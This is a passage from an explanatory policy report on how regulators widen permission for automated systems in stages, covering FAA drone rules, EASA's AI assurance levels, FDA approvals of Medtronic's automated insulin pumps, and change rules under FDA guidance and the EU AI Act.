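In 2020 the FAA proposed to tie testing to population density in this way, and to have each drone's certificate limit it to the highest density it had qualified for. The agency dropped this approach in its final criteria because population density is based on where people live, which may differ from where they are when a drone flies over. A drone might cross a crowded city along an empty strip of parkland, or fly over an industrial district with few residents but many daytime workers. The FAA now bases the test on the "operating environment" that the manufacturer describes. This can match the real risk more closely, but it leaves more to negotiation between the manufacturer and the agency.

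A long failure-free test also discourages changes to the design. EASA pointed this out in its comments, and the FAA said it was still developing procedures for modified drones. The problem is especially serious for software, which a company may want to update every few weeks. The company might delay a safety fix if every update required a new test, but if no update did, the certificate would soon describe software that the drones no longer used.

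The certificate covers only the design. As with twin-engine airliners, the company that flies the aircraft needs its own permission, and the FAA can attach further limits to that permission.

### Part 108: limits on fleets and places

American drone operators need a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would replace this case-by-case system with two kinds of permission. An operating permit would cover lower-risk flights, and an operating certificate would cover larger fleets, heavier drones and more crowded places.

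The FAA's proposed rules for flying drones beyond visual line of sight sort places into five categories, from remote land (1) to the centres of major cities (5). DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the limits for permits.

| Use | Heaviest drone | Most active drones | Highest density category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 | 3 |
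| Aerial surveying | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
| Civic work, such as public safety | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 pounds | 50 | 2 |

Category 3 includes suburbs, according to Supply Chain Dive. A delivery company that wanted to fly more than 100 drones, or to serve a denser area, would need a certificate. It would then have to set up a safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing hazards), adopt a training programme that the FAA accepts, pass validation tests and submit to closer oversight.

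The fleet limit restricts total harm. A hundred drones each flying four hours a day log 146,000 hours a year. If they crashed once every 2,000 hours, the rate allowed in the invented suburb, there would be 73 crashes a year and one or two people struck. At the same rate, a fleet of 1,000 would have ten times as many crashes and people struck. The smaller fleet would still produce evidence quickly, since it would fly 6,000 hours in 15 days.

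According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would report to the agency under the proposal each drone's flight hours, along with unplanned landings, losses of control, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. But an operator would move from a permit to a certificate mainly through a review of its plans and safety system, with no published failure rate to meet. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) describes industry requests that proven safety records under existing waivers count towards permission.

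Part 108 would also let drones fly without a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test their drones against standards developed by industry and accepted by the FAA, and declare that the drones comply. This would speed up approval, but the amount of failure-free flying required would then depend largely on those standards.

Density categories address the risk to people on the ground but barely address collisions in the air. The proposal would sometimes give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, though not near airports. AOPA, an association of private pilots, objected that drones should be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, including those that do not broadcast. The FAA reopened comments on this issue in January 2026. In February, the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the FAA had not planned the further steps needed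 for drones and other aircraft to communicate with each other.

The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, without publishing the text. The agency missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Delivery companies still fly under older air-carrier rules. The FAA is also widening its trials of flights beyond the pilot's sight. Up to eight new participants will join the programme, according to AirPro News (2026), in *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*.

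### Software that learns from data

Flight tests can show that a drone crashes less than once in a few thousand hours, but they cannot show that an airliner is safe enough. Regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to have a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour, and by the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure.

Regulators therefore rely on design assurance, which is evidence gathered before a system enters service that its developers built and checked it properly. For conventional aviation software, developers write down what each part must do, trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code. They must complete more checks when a failure would have worse consequences.

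Machine learning breaks this chain because a neural network that recognises runways gets its behaviour from millions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. An engineer can read all of them without finding the part that distinguishes a runway from a motorway.

EASA's answer is a process it calls learning assurance. The developer first defines the conditions in which the software will work, such as the types of runway, weather and light. It then shows that the training data cover those conditions, documents the training, and tests the software on data not used in training. Finally, it checks that the software behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

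How much the developer must show depends partly on how much authority the AI has. EASA's guidance on machine learning, which it updated in 2024, defines three levels:

- At Level 1, assistance, the AI gives a person information or suggestions. It might point out a nearby aircraft or propose an airport for a diversion.
- At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the AI also makes some decisions and carries them out, while a person works with it and can take over.
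- At Level 3, advanced automation, the AI decides and acts with little human supervision or none.

These levels describe different operating scopes, but EASA has not set a number of safe flight hours after which a system can move to the next level. To move a system from advising people at Level 1 to working with them as part of a team at Level 2, a developer would have to make a new safety case. EASA has, however, developed its own guidance in stages. It published guidance for Level 1 in 2021, added Level 2 in 2024 and left Level 3 for later.

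In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, including assurance, human factors and ethics. It also shows how aviation could meet the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these specifications to particular parts of aviation.

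The FAA has moved more slowly towards rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends that the agency and industry start with lower-risk uses and apply what they learn to more demanding ones. It does not set failure rates or flight hours for any step. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Developers can check a fixed system before release and check each new version in the same way. A system that changes in flight would need continuing checks, because it would soon differ from the version that passed the tests.

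The balance between the two kinds of evidence therefore varies.

| Arrangement | Evidence before permission | Evidence from service |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners, usual route | Design review and test flights | Engine shutdown rate, which helps open the gate |
| FAA drone type certificate | Failure-free test flights and deliberate failures | No set failure rate for wider use |
| Proposed Part 108 | Declared compliance with standards; safety system for certificates | Reports of hours and failures, with no set rate for wider use |
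| EASA, Levels 1 and 2 | Learning assurance and human-factors checks | Recorded data, to check that the safety case still holds |
| FAA AI roadmap | Assurance of each fixed version | Experience with lower-risk uses; continuing checks if the AI changes |

### What each kind of evidence misses

The two regulators disagreed over software when the FAA consulted on its drone criteria. EASA suggested that manufacturers follow a structured development process for critical software. ALPA, an airline pilots' union, asked for basic software engineering principles and at least the safety standards that apply to airliner systems. The FAA declined to require either the structured process or the airliner standards. It preferred to test the drone as a whole, and said the airliner methods would be inappropriate for a small, less complex aircraft.

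EASA and ALPA had good reason to worry about rare faults. A software fault that causes a crash once in 100,000 flight hours has a 6% chance of appearing in a 6,000-hour test. In a fleet that flies 146,000 hours a year, the same fault would cause a crash about every eight months. Engineers who examined the software might find the fault before the first flight.

ALPA also questioned whether one pilot could supervise twenty drones, since several might need help at once. The FAA replied that the manufacturer must test at that ratio, and that the drone will fail the test if the ratio leads to a loss of control or containment. But if drones rarely need help, two may never need it at the same time during testing. ALPA's examples, satellite interference and unexpected gusts, could also affect all twenty at once, much as bad fuel planning can stop both engines of an airliner.

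One reason to gather evidence from service is that designers overlook some operating conditions. If a developer forgets that low sun on a wet runway can dazzle a camera, its list of operating conditions will omit this, and its training and test data may too. The system could then pass every check without being tested in those conditions. The oil losses on early twin-engine ocean flights were a similar surprise.

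How much a regulator can learn from service also depends on how much harm a failure could do. A small delivery drone carries nobody, so a regulator may tolerate some crashes over thinly populated land and learn from them. It cannot do the same with airliners, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from design assurance before passengers board. The regulator can then use service data to test the assumptions behind that assurance while the AI has limited authority.

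A developer can gather some of that data without giving the AI any authority. The software can run in the background on ordinary flights while engineers compare its decisions with the pilots', as Oxipit did with radiologists. Thousands of flights would expose it to weather and airports missing from the training data. But pilots have to use the system before the developer can learn how they respond to its advice, or whether they stop checking the runway themselves after a few hundred correct answers.

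## Automated insulin pumps: from supervised trials to wider patient groups

An automated insulin pump can injure only the person who wears it, so a regulator can start with a few closely watched patients. Since 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed these pumps for steadily wider groups, starting with adults and teenagers with type 1 diabetes and later adding young children and people with type 2 diabetes.

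Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar. In severe cases the person needs someone else's help and may have a seizure, lose consciousness or, rarely, die. Too little insulin can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. An automated pump adjusts the dose day and night without anyone approving each change.

### How the pump chooses a dose

FDA guidance from 2012 on "artificial pancreas" systems describes a loop in which a sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then picks up the effect, and the algorithm calculates again. In Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, a new reading arrives every five minutes.

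Medtronic's earlier MiniMed 670G was the first system the FDA approved for adjusting background insulin automatically. According to *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes*, a review for general doctors, it uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller. In its basic form, this adds three terms:

dose rate = *a* × (glucose now − target) + *b* × (sum of past differences from target) + *c* × (speed at which glucose is rising)

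The settings *a*, *b* and *c* determine how strongly the pump reacts to each term. The 670G also accounts for insulin it has already delivered, which helps prevent it from giving too much while earlier doses are still working.

Engineers have long used the same kind of formula to control ovens and steer ships, and few people would call it AI. The 670G and 780G both adapt to their users by adjusting a formula that engineers wrote, not a trained neural network. The 670G's program "learns a patient's personal needs", according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic gets FDA approval for automated insulin delivery device* (2016), and the 780G adapts each day. Because engineers wrote the formula, the FDA can ask for a description detailed enough to recreate the algorithm, and for tests of every combination of its adjustable settings.

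The pumps are still a useful case for AI regulation, because the software acts on uncertain measurements and nobody checks each dose. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may give too much insulin. When the 780G detects unreliable sensor data, it gives a cautious fixed dose for up to 90 minutes and then returns control to the wearer.

### From the hospital to the home

The 2012 guidance recommends reducing supervision in steps. Early studies involve a few patients in a hospital, where a medical team can intervene. Later ones might take place in a hotel or at a diabetes camp, where patients eat and exercise more freely but staff stay nearby. In the final study, patients use the finished system at home, at work or at school.

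Before reducing supervision, the company should show that the system can cope with bad sensor readings. A rare fault may never occur by chance in a short test, so the company can feed in false readings, such as a value that is far too high or a rising trend when glucose is falling. Drone manufacturers disable motors in flight for the same reason.

The patient group also widens in stages. The guidance suggests starting with adults who have used a pump for more than six months and will prick a finger at least four times a day to check their glucose. Children generally come later, because adults are better able to respond when a device goes wrong.

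Companies set success criteria and stopping rules in advance. A study might stop, for example, if three patients in a row had to drop out for safety reasons. But the guidance allows early studies to use general criteria and to have too few patients for statistical analysis, as they usually do. It sets no maximum rate of severe hypoglycaemia. A company with good evidence from elsewhere may also ask to skip a stage. The move from hospital to home therefore depends mostly on a judgement that the company has dealt with the known hazards, as early approval of the Boeing 777 did.

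FDA (2014) describes a more formal process, called staged approval, in its general guidance on medical device trials. If a safety question remains open, the FDA can let a company enrol some of the planned patients while the company collects the missing evidence. The company may enrol more once the FDA has accepted the new data. In the guidance's example, a trial needs 300 patients, and the FDA wants a week of safety data on the first 30. It approves 50 to begin with, so that enrolment can continue while it reviews those data.

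If none of 30 patients has a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as about 1 in 10, by the rule of three. This gate can therefore catch common problems but not rare ones. It also limits harm, because a device that injured 1 patient in 10 would injure about 5 people in a first stage of 50, compared with 30 in the full trial.

The FDA advises against staged approval if the early data are likely to lead to changes in the device or in how the trial measures success. In that case, it prefers a separate small study, since results from two different designs would be hard to interpret together. The agency cannot reject a trial just because its design may be too weak to support later approval, though it can warn the company. A trial can therefore be safe enough to begin and still fail to produce the evidence needed for the next stage.

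### What 124 patients could show

In the main trial of the 670G, 94 adults and 30 adolescents used the system day and night for three months. None had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. The investigators attributed none of the four serious adverse events to the device. On 28 September 2016, three months after Medtronic applied, the FDA approved the pump for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes.

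A three-month trial of 124 people provides about 31 patient-years of data. With no cases of severe hypoglycaemia, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 ÷ 31, or about 10 cases per 100 patient-years. If the true rate were 3 per 100 patient-years, there would still have been a 39% chance of no cases. The adolescents alone provided only 7.5 patient-years, so the upper bound for them is 40 per 100.

*Closed-loop systems*, a review of the technology, lists the results of a later six-month trial of a different system in 133 children and adolescents. Three cases of severe hypoglycaemia occurred with ordinary pumps and four with automated ones. If the two groups were the same size, the rate with ordinary pumps was about 9 per 100 patient-years, which is a rough comparison for the 670G. The 670G's record of no severe hypoglycaemia was therefore too short to show that it led to fewer cases than an ordinary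 pump would in patients like these.

The 2012 guidance had recommended a control group whose members used a sensor and pump without the algorithm. The 670G trial had no control group, so it provides limited evidence of the system's benefits. A control group would have helped most in measuring effects on common outcomes, such as average glucose. The trial would still have been too small to measure an effect on severe hypoglycaemia.

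The FDA had reasons to accept this uncertainty. People with type 1 diabetes already risk hypoglycaemia every day when they choose their own doses, and many had told the agency they would accept reasonable risks to have automated pumps. Later randomised trials support their view. In five of the trials listed in *Closed-loop systems*, automated pumps kept patients' glucose within the recommended range for 1.6 to 3 more hours a day than the comparison treatment did. There were seven cases of severe hypoglycaemia in the automated groups and six in the comparison groups.

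### Younger children and newer pumps

Medtronic ran a separate trial for children aged 7 to 13. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports 13,738 patient-days without severe hypoglycaemia. One child had ketoacidosis before using the system and left the study.

The total of 13,738 days includes a run-in period before the main study phase. The paper reports 76 episodes of severe high blood sugar, or 0.71 per 100 patient-days, so the main phase must have lasted about 10,700 patient-days, or 29 patient-years. The upper bound on severe hypoglycaemia is again about 10 per 100 patient-years. Even 29 patient-years overstates how much the trial tested the algorithm, because the children typically had automatic mode on for only 81% of the time.

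The FDA extended approval to this age group on 21 June 2018 (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*, 2018). Its later summary for the 780G describes the rest of the sequence (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)*, 2025).

| Date | Change in the United States |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | FDA approves the 670G for type 1 diabetes, ages 14 and over |
| June 2018 | FDA extends the 670G to ages 7 to 13 |
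| August 2020 | FDA approves the 770G, a 670G with Bluetooth, for ages 2 and over |
| May 2023 | The 780G goes on sale for type 1 diabetes, ages 7 and over |
| April 2025 | FDA approves an updated algorithm and a new sensor for the 780G |
| August 2025 | FDA extends the 780G to adults with type 2 diabetes who need insulin |

The permitted tasks grew as well as the age range. The 670G automatically adjusts the background supply of insulin, and the 780G can also give extra doses to correct high glucose. The 780G started with a narrower age range than the 770G, so children under 7 could use the older model but did not at first have access to the new function.

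### Type 2 diabetes

The FDA had already cleared two competing systems for adults with type 2 diabetes, Insulet's Omnipod 5 in 2024 and Tandem's Control-IQ+ in early 2025. The evidence for the 780G came from a two-phase trial with no control group. Phase 1 included 95 people, who used the pump for about three months with an older sensor and algorithm. Phase 2 included 302 people, 66 of them from Phase 1, who used a new sensor and an updated algorithm.

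HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average blood sugar over about three months, improved, falling by 0.7 percentage points both in Phase 1 and among new participants in Phase 2. The share of time that blood sugar was in the recommended range rose from 72% to 78% in Phase 1 and from 77% to 84% in Phase 2.

The larger share in Phase 2 is hard to interpret because Medtronic had changed both the sensor and the algorithm. The new sensor also tends to read too low when glucose is high, which would make the pump's results look better than they were. The pump's own sensor supplied both the input for its doses and most of the measurements of its success, so an independent laboratory test was essential. The FDA relied on one such test, HbA1c, to confirm that glucose had fallen.

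No participants had severe hypoglycaemia in Phase 1. Phase 2 had two reports of it, neither of which the FDA's summary attributes to the device. The table compares the upper bounds for severe hypoglycaemia from any cause. Where the sources give no total exposure, the figures assume that each participant used the pump for three months.

| Trial | Approximate patient-years | Severe hypoglycaemia | Upper bound per 100 patient-years |
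|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, ages 14 and over | 31 | 0 | 10 |
| 670G, ages 7 to 13, main phase | 29 | 0 | 10 |
| 780G, type 2, Phase 1 | 24 | 0 | 13 |
| 780G, type 2, Phase 2 | 76 | 2 | 8 |

Phase 2 had more than twice the exposure of the original 670G trial, but its upper bound was only slightly lower because two cases occurred. If the regulator counted only cases caused by the device, the bound would fall to about 4. Deciding what caused each case therefore matters as much here as it did for engine shutdowns. An algorithm that gives slightly too much insulin to someone who has skipped a meal may contribute to a case that investigators attribute to the skipped meal.

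Glucose readings are much more plentiful. Sensors recorded about 7 million in automatic mode during Phase 2. The readings quickly show whether typical control is getting better or worse, which makes them attractive for deciding whether to widen use. But the FDA notes that nobody has yet validated such measures as substitutes for clinical outcomes. A pump could improve average glucose control while occasionally giving a patient a dangerous dose.

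The approval also covers people the trial excluded. Phase 2 excluded anyone with a history of heart attack, angina or several other heart conditions. Both phases excluded people who, at least twice in the previous six months, had needed medical help for severe hypoglycaemia or had a seizure or coma from it. Neither the approved use nor the listed contraindications (reasons not to use the device) exclude these people, so doctors must decide whether the trial results apply to them.

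Medtronic also wanted to sell the updated algorithm with both the older and newer sensors, but had not tested it with the older one in a clinical trial. The FDA considered the update more aggressive overall and thought it might increase the risk of hypoglycaemia. Medtronic supplied simulations from a model of virtual patients, but the model had not yet been validated.

The newer version of the algorithm had not been tested in people with type 2 diabetes, so the FDA relied on other evidence. Data from everyday use by people with type 1 diabetes showed no important difference between the algorithm versions, and the older version had performed similarly in people with type 1 and type 2. People with type 2 also tend to have steadier glucose and a lower risk of hypoglycaemia. The agency concluded that the newer version was unlikely to be unsafe for them.

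This argument is reasonable, and it resembles using short flights to judge engines for ocean routes. Experience with a riskier group can support permission for a less risky one, but only if the new group is less risky in the ways that matter. Adults with type 2 diabetes may be older and have other illnesses, and a fall caused by low blood sugar could do them more harm.

### When the hardware fails

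In late 2019 Medtronic began recalling pumps in its 600 series, including the 670G, because the retainer ring that holds the insulin reservoir in place could break or go missing. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, even if the algorithm had calculated the right dose.

A three-month trial is poorly suited to finding this kind of fault. As an invented example, suppose one pump in 200 develops a dangerous crack each year. A trial with 31 patient-years of exposure would have a 14% chance of including a cracked pump. Among 100,000 users, 500 pumps would crack every year. If cracks appeared only after a year or two of knocks and reservoir changes, a three-month trial would miss them.

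To correct such a fault, the manufacturer has to repair or replace the part, and the pump can stay on the market meanwhile. Stepping back to adults only would not help if adults' rings broke as often as children's. According to the FDA's 2025 summary, neither the 670G nor the 770G has been withdrawn from the market over safety or effectiveness. A product can have a serious recall without being withdrawn, so a regulator reviewing its history should look for both recalls and withdrawals.

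Simpler parts of the system can fail too. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* describes a 12-week randomised trial in which 46 people used an automated system. One had ketoacidosis because the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, had failed. The investigators classed the case as unrelated to the automated therapy. That one case gives a ketoacidosis rate of 8.7 per 100 patient-years, with an upper bound of about 41.

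Excluding this case makes sense when judging only the algorithm, but the regulator is permitting use of the whole system, and a blocked tube can hurt people as badly as a bad calculation. The five trials mentioned earlier, including this one, had four cases of ketoacidosis in the automated groups and none in the comparison groups. If the groups were equally large and equally at risk, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four cases occurring in the automated groups. This is weak evidence of a problem, but it is a good reason to count every case in later studies.

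### Studies after approval

In its 2012 guidance, the FDA expected most artificial pancreas systems to need a study after approval to assess their long-term performance in everyday use. It required one for the 670G, according to Potts in *FDA Approves Artificial Pancreas*. But the approval order, which came with conditions, let Medtronic begin selling the pump immediately to everyone aged 14 and over, without finishing the study first.

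The FDA approved a plan for the study on 22 December 2016, twelve weeks after it approved the pump, according to Beudamed's *P160017 S004*, a copy of the agency's record. The agency approved an "Outcomes Study" as part of this work on 31 August 2018, according to another copied record, Beudamed's *P160017 S050*. It had extended its approval of the pump to younger children ten weeks earlier, without waiting for the Outcomes Study's results.

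Granting permission before a study is finished weakens the company's incentive to finish on time. A company that needs the results before it can sell to a new group loses money with every month of delay, but one that already has permission loses little unless the regulator is prepared to penalise it. The FDA's public database includes the reporting schedule and progress record for the 670G study, so the public can see delays. To strengthen the incentive, the agency could refuse to approve a pump for more patient groups while a required study was overdue, but children might then have to wait longer for a pump that would help them.

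The size of the study matters as much as its timing. Lowering the upper bound on severe hypoglycaemia to 1 per 100 patient-years would take 300 patient-years without a case, such as 300 people each followed for a year. A year-long study could also reveal parts that wear out after the first few months.

Everyday use produces far more exposure than any of these trials. Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*, a database entry on a further approval in December 2025, lists 9 million patient-days of real-world data from the 670G. That is nearly 25,000 patient-years, about 800 times the exposure in the original trial. A pump can record glucose readings automatically, but someone has to report seizures and hospital visits. Without those reports, the data cannot establish the rate of severe harm.

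## Changes to approved AI products in the United States and the European Union

When Medtronic updated the dosing algorithm in its 780G insulin pump, the FDA had to decide how far the older version's record applied to the new one. Any regulator that widens an AI system's permitted use based on past performance will face this problem, because developers change their software often. A hospital may have 3,000 error-free readings from an older version of an X-ray tool when it switches to a new version that it has no readings from.

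The United States and the European Union both let a company describe future changes to an AI product when it first seeks approval, and then make those changes without a fresh review.

### How an FDA change plan works

Medical device companies have traditionally needed a new FDA submission for each significant change to their software. A predetermined change control plan lets a company describe some of those changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without another marketing submission.

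According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its current guidance for AI devices, a plan has three parts. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a law firm's summary of a parallel draft for all devices, explains what goes into each:

- The description of modifications lists every planned change and the reason for it.
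- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve. If there are several changes, a table shows which tests apply to which.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray software in the first section plans to retrain it on images from portable machines. The description would state that change. The protocol might require the new version to miss no more disease than the old one on images the developers had never used. In the impact assessment, the maker would consider whether retraining might improve results on portable machines but worsen them on fixed ones.

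If the new version passes, the company can release it. The FDA has agreed to the conditions in advance, but the company runs the tests and judges the results. A change outside the plan may still need a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart to help companies decide whether one is needed (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

### Better performance, but not wider use

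These plans can improve how a device performs in its existing use, but they are poorly suited to widening that use. According to the AI guidance, in the copy published by Innolitics, the protocol is meant to keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations", meaning the patients the device already covers.

The draft for all devices is more explicit. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, the draft treats a plan as unsuitable for adding a new patient population, responding to a safety problem or recall, or making changes that may need new clinical data. A company could therefore use a plan to improve how well its software reads adults' X-rays, but it would need a new submission to use the software for children. Medtronic likewise needed separate FDA approval each time it extended its pumps to younger patients.

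Leaving safety fixes out of the plans makes sense, because a company cannot describe a fix for a fault it has not found. As a result, though, the plans are of little use for the most urgent changes.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which only 28 (17%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. These figures do not measure how many companies have used a plan to release an update.

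### The second version of Fibresolve

IMVARIA is one company that has used its plan. Its software, Fibresolve, reads chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the developers, describe how they tested the second version.

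Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these details are missing, the software falls back on version 1.

The developers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients, whose cases had supported the original authorisation. Doctors had already settled each diagnosis, using a surgical tissue sample in 95% of cases. The developers had not used data from any of these patients to train either version.

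| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan required version 2 to identify clearly more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly rule out the disease in more than 80% of those without it. Version 2 also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance. It met both requirements.

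The fixed minimum is stricter than the comparison for finding disease. If version 2 had found four fewer patients than version 1, it could still have passed the comparison. But it would have failed the minimum, because 30 out of 83 patients is not clearly more than 30%.

The results do not prove that version 2 is better. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. On thin-slice scans, the kind the software is designed for, version 2 identified 23 of 40 patients with the disease and version 1 identified 22.

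The update also did not fix a known weakness. Both versions identified only 12% of the patients who had the disease but whose lung capacity was still good. If IMVARIA tests many later versions on the same 300 patients, one may eventually pass by chance, so the company will need new cases from time to time.

### How the EU AI Act treats changes

The strictest rules in the AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The assessment is tied to the intended purpose that the provider chooses.

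Outside bodies assess many high-risk products, including medical devices, that already need independent checks under other laws. But for most stand-alone uses, such as hiring and education, the provider assesses its own system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out.

In the European Union, a change needs no new assessment if the provider planned it and the first assessment covered it. The same applies to planned changes that the system makes as it learns from use. An unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as new and requires another assessment.

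The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Fibresolve's additional neural network might therefore require a new assessment under the Act, unless the first assessment covered it.

It is often unclear when wider use becomes a new purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical retailer with a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds video analysis and uses the tool to decide on promotions, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only starts using the tool for every job it advertises, or lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist, the answer is less certain. A staged system would need to control these kinds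 of change in operating scope.

Official guidance has not yet settled the matter. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). CERRE reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

A change to one system can also make another system's record out of date. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital AI gives each patient a risk score before surgery, and a second uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. An update makes the first AI more accurate but shifts its scores. The second may then perform worse, even though its own software has not changed.

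### When the EU rules take effect

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

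Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason not to make major improvements to older software, because doing so would bring it under the full rules.

The table compares how the two regimes handle different changes.

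| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement covered by the original plan or assessment | No new submission | No new assessment |
| Major change that the company did not plan | May need a new submission | New assessment if it affects compliance |
| New group of patients or users | New submission for a new patient group | New assessment if it alters the intended purpose |
| Fix for a newly discovered safety fault | Unsuitable for a plan, under the draft for all devices | May count as maintenance if it does not affect compliance |

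### Testing in the EU before sale

The AI Act also lets companies try out systems under supervision before selling them. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan can include testing in real conditions. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, though countries may share one.

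Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They need the participants' informed consent and a plan that states where the test will take place, who will be involved and how long it will last. *Article 60* limits a test to six months, which can be extended. The authorities can suspend or end a test, or require changes to it, if a serious incident occurs or the company breaks the conditions. They can also waive the time limit for tests inside a sandbox, according to SpringLex (2024), a copy of the Act.

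The Digital Omnibus extended this kind of testing to medical devices and other regulated products. It also lets each country decide whether to allow similar tests for products such as machinery. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

Six months may be too short to measure a rare failure. At the pace of the Singapore polyclinic in the first section, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be between 1 in 600 and 1 in 900 after six months without a failure. A test at several busy hospitals could give a much lower bound.

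### Who decides when use grows

A real-world test is much like the first stage of a staged authorisation, because the company works within a fixed scope and the authorities can stop the test. An authority could agree to a series of tests, each with more people or in more places than the last. But the Act does not set a failure rate that a company must meet before it moves to a larger test.

Once the system is on the market, its provider can offer it throughout the EU for its whole intended purpose and decides how quickly to expand. Authorities monitor the system, partly through reports of serious incidents, and can restrict or withdraw it. If the provider of a hiring tool later widens its purpose, the provider carries out the new assessment without needing a regulator's approval.

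The FDA has more control over expansion. It can authorise a device for a narrow group of patients, require a follow-up study, and wait for a new submission before allowing a wider group to use it. But the company decides when to apply, and the FDA has no general rule that ties the next permission to a failure rate measured in everyday use. Its approval also does not usually limit how many eligible patients can use a device, whereas the proposed drone permits would limit the size of a fleet.

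Both regimes are therefore better suited to approving a product for a stated use and then monitoring it than to widening that use in steps. Utah's sandbox, described in the next section, comes closer to staged authorisation.

### Should every update reset the record?

If a regulator did widen permission in stages, the simplest way to handle updates would be to restart the count of stable performance after each one. A small change can have large effects, as with the updated lung-scan tool in the first section, and a company may not know in advance which changes will matter. This rule would also remove the temptation to describe a major rewrite as routine maintenance.

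But some gates would then never open. If the X-ray software makes 10,000 readings a month and its developer updates it monthly, no version would complete more than 10,000 readings, so the upper bound could never fall below about 1 in 3,300. A gate that required a bound of 1 in 5,000 would need 15,000 readings without a dangerous miss, which would take six weeks without an update.

The developer could stop updating the software for six weeks. But if its engineers found a fault in the fifth week, before it had caused a dangerous miss, the company would lose five weeks of evidence by releasing the fix. It might be tempted to delay the fix, as might a drone maker that had to repeat its failure-free flights after every update.

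CERRE similarly warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification under the AI Act would discourage companies from improving their systems. It recommends that routine updates generally not require a new assessment. Some companies that contributed to CERRE's work would benefit from that approach, but the incentive it describes is real. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, also warns that without change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements to surgical AI.

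### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A regulator can avoid both extremes by asking how much of the old evidence still applies. For software that reads images, the developer can run the new version on old cases, as IMVARIA did.

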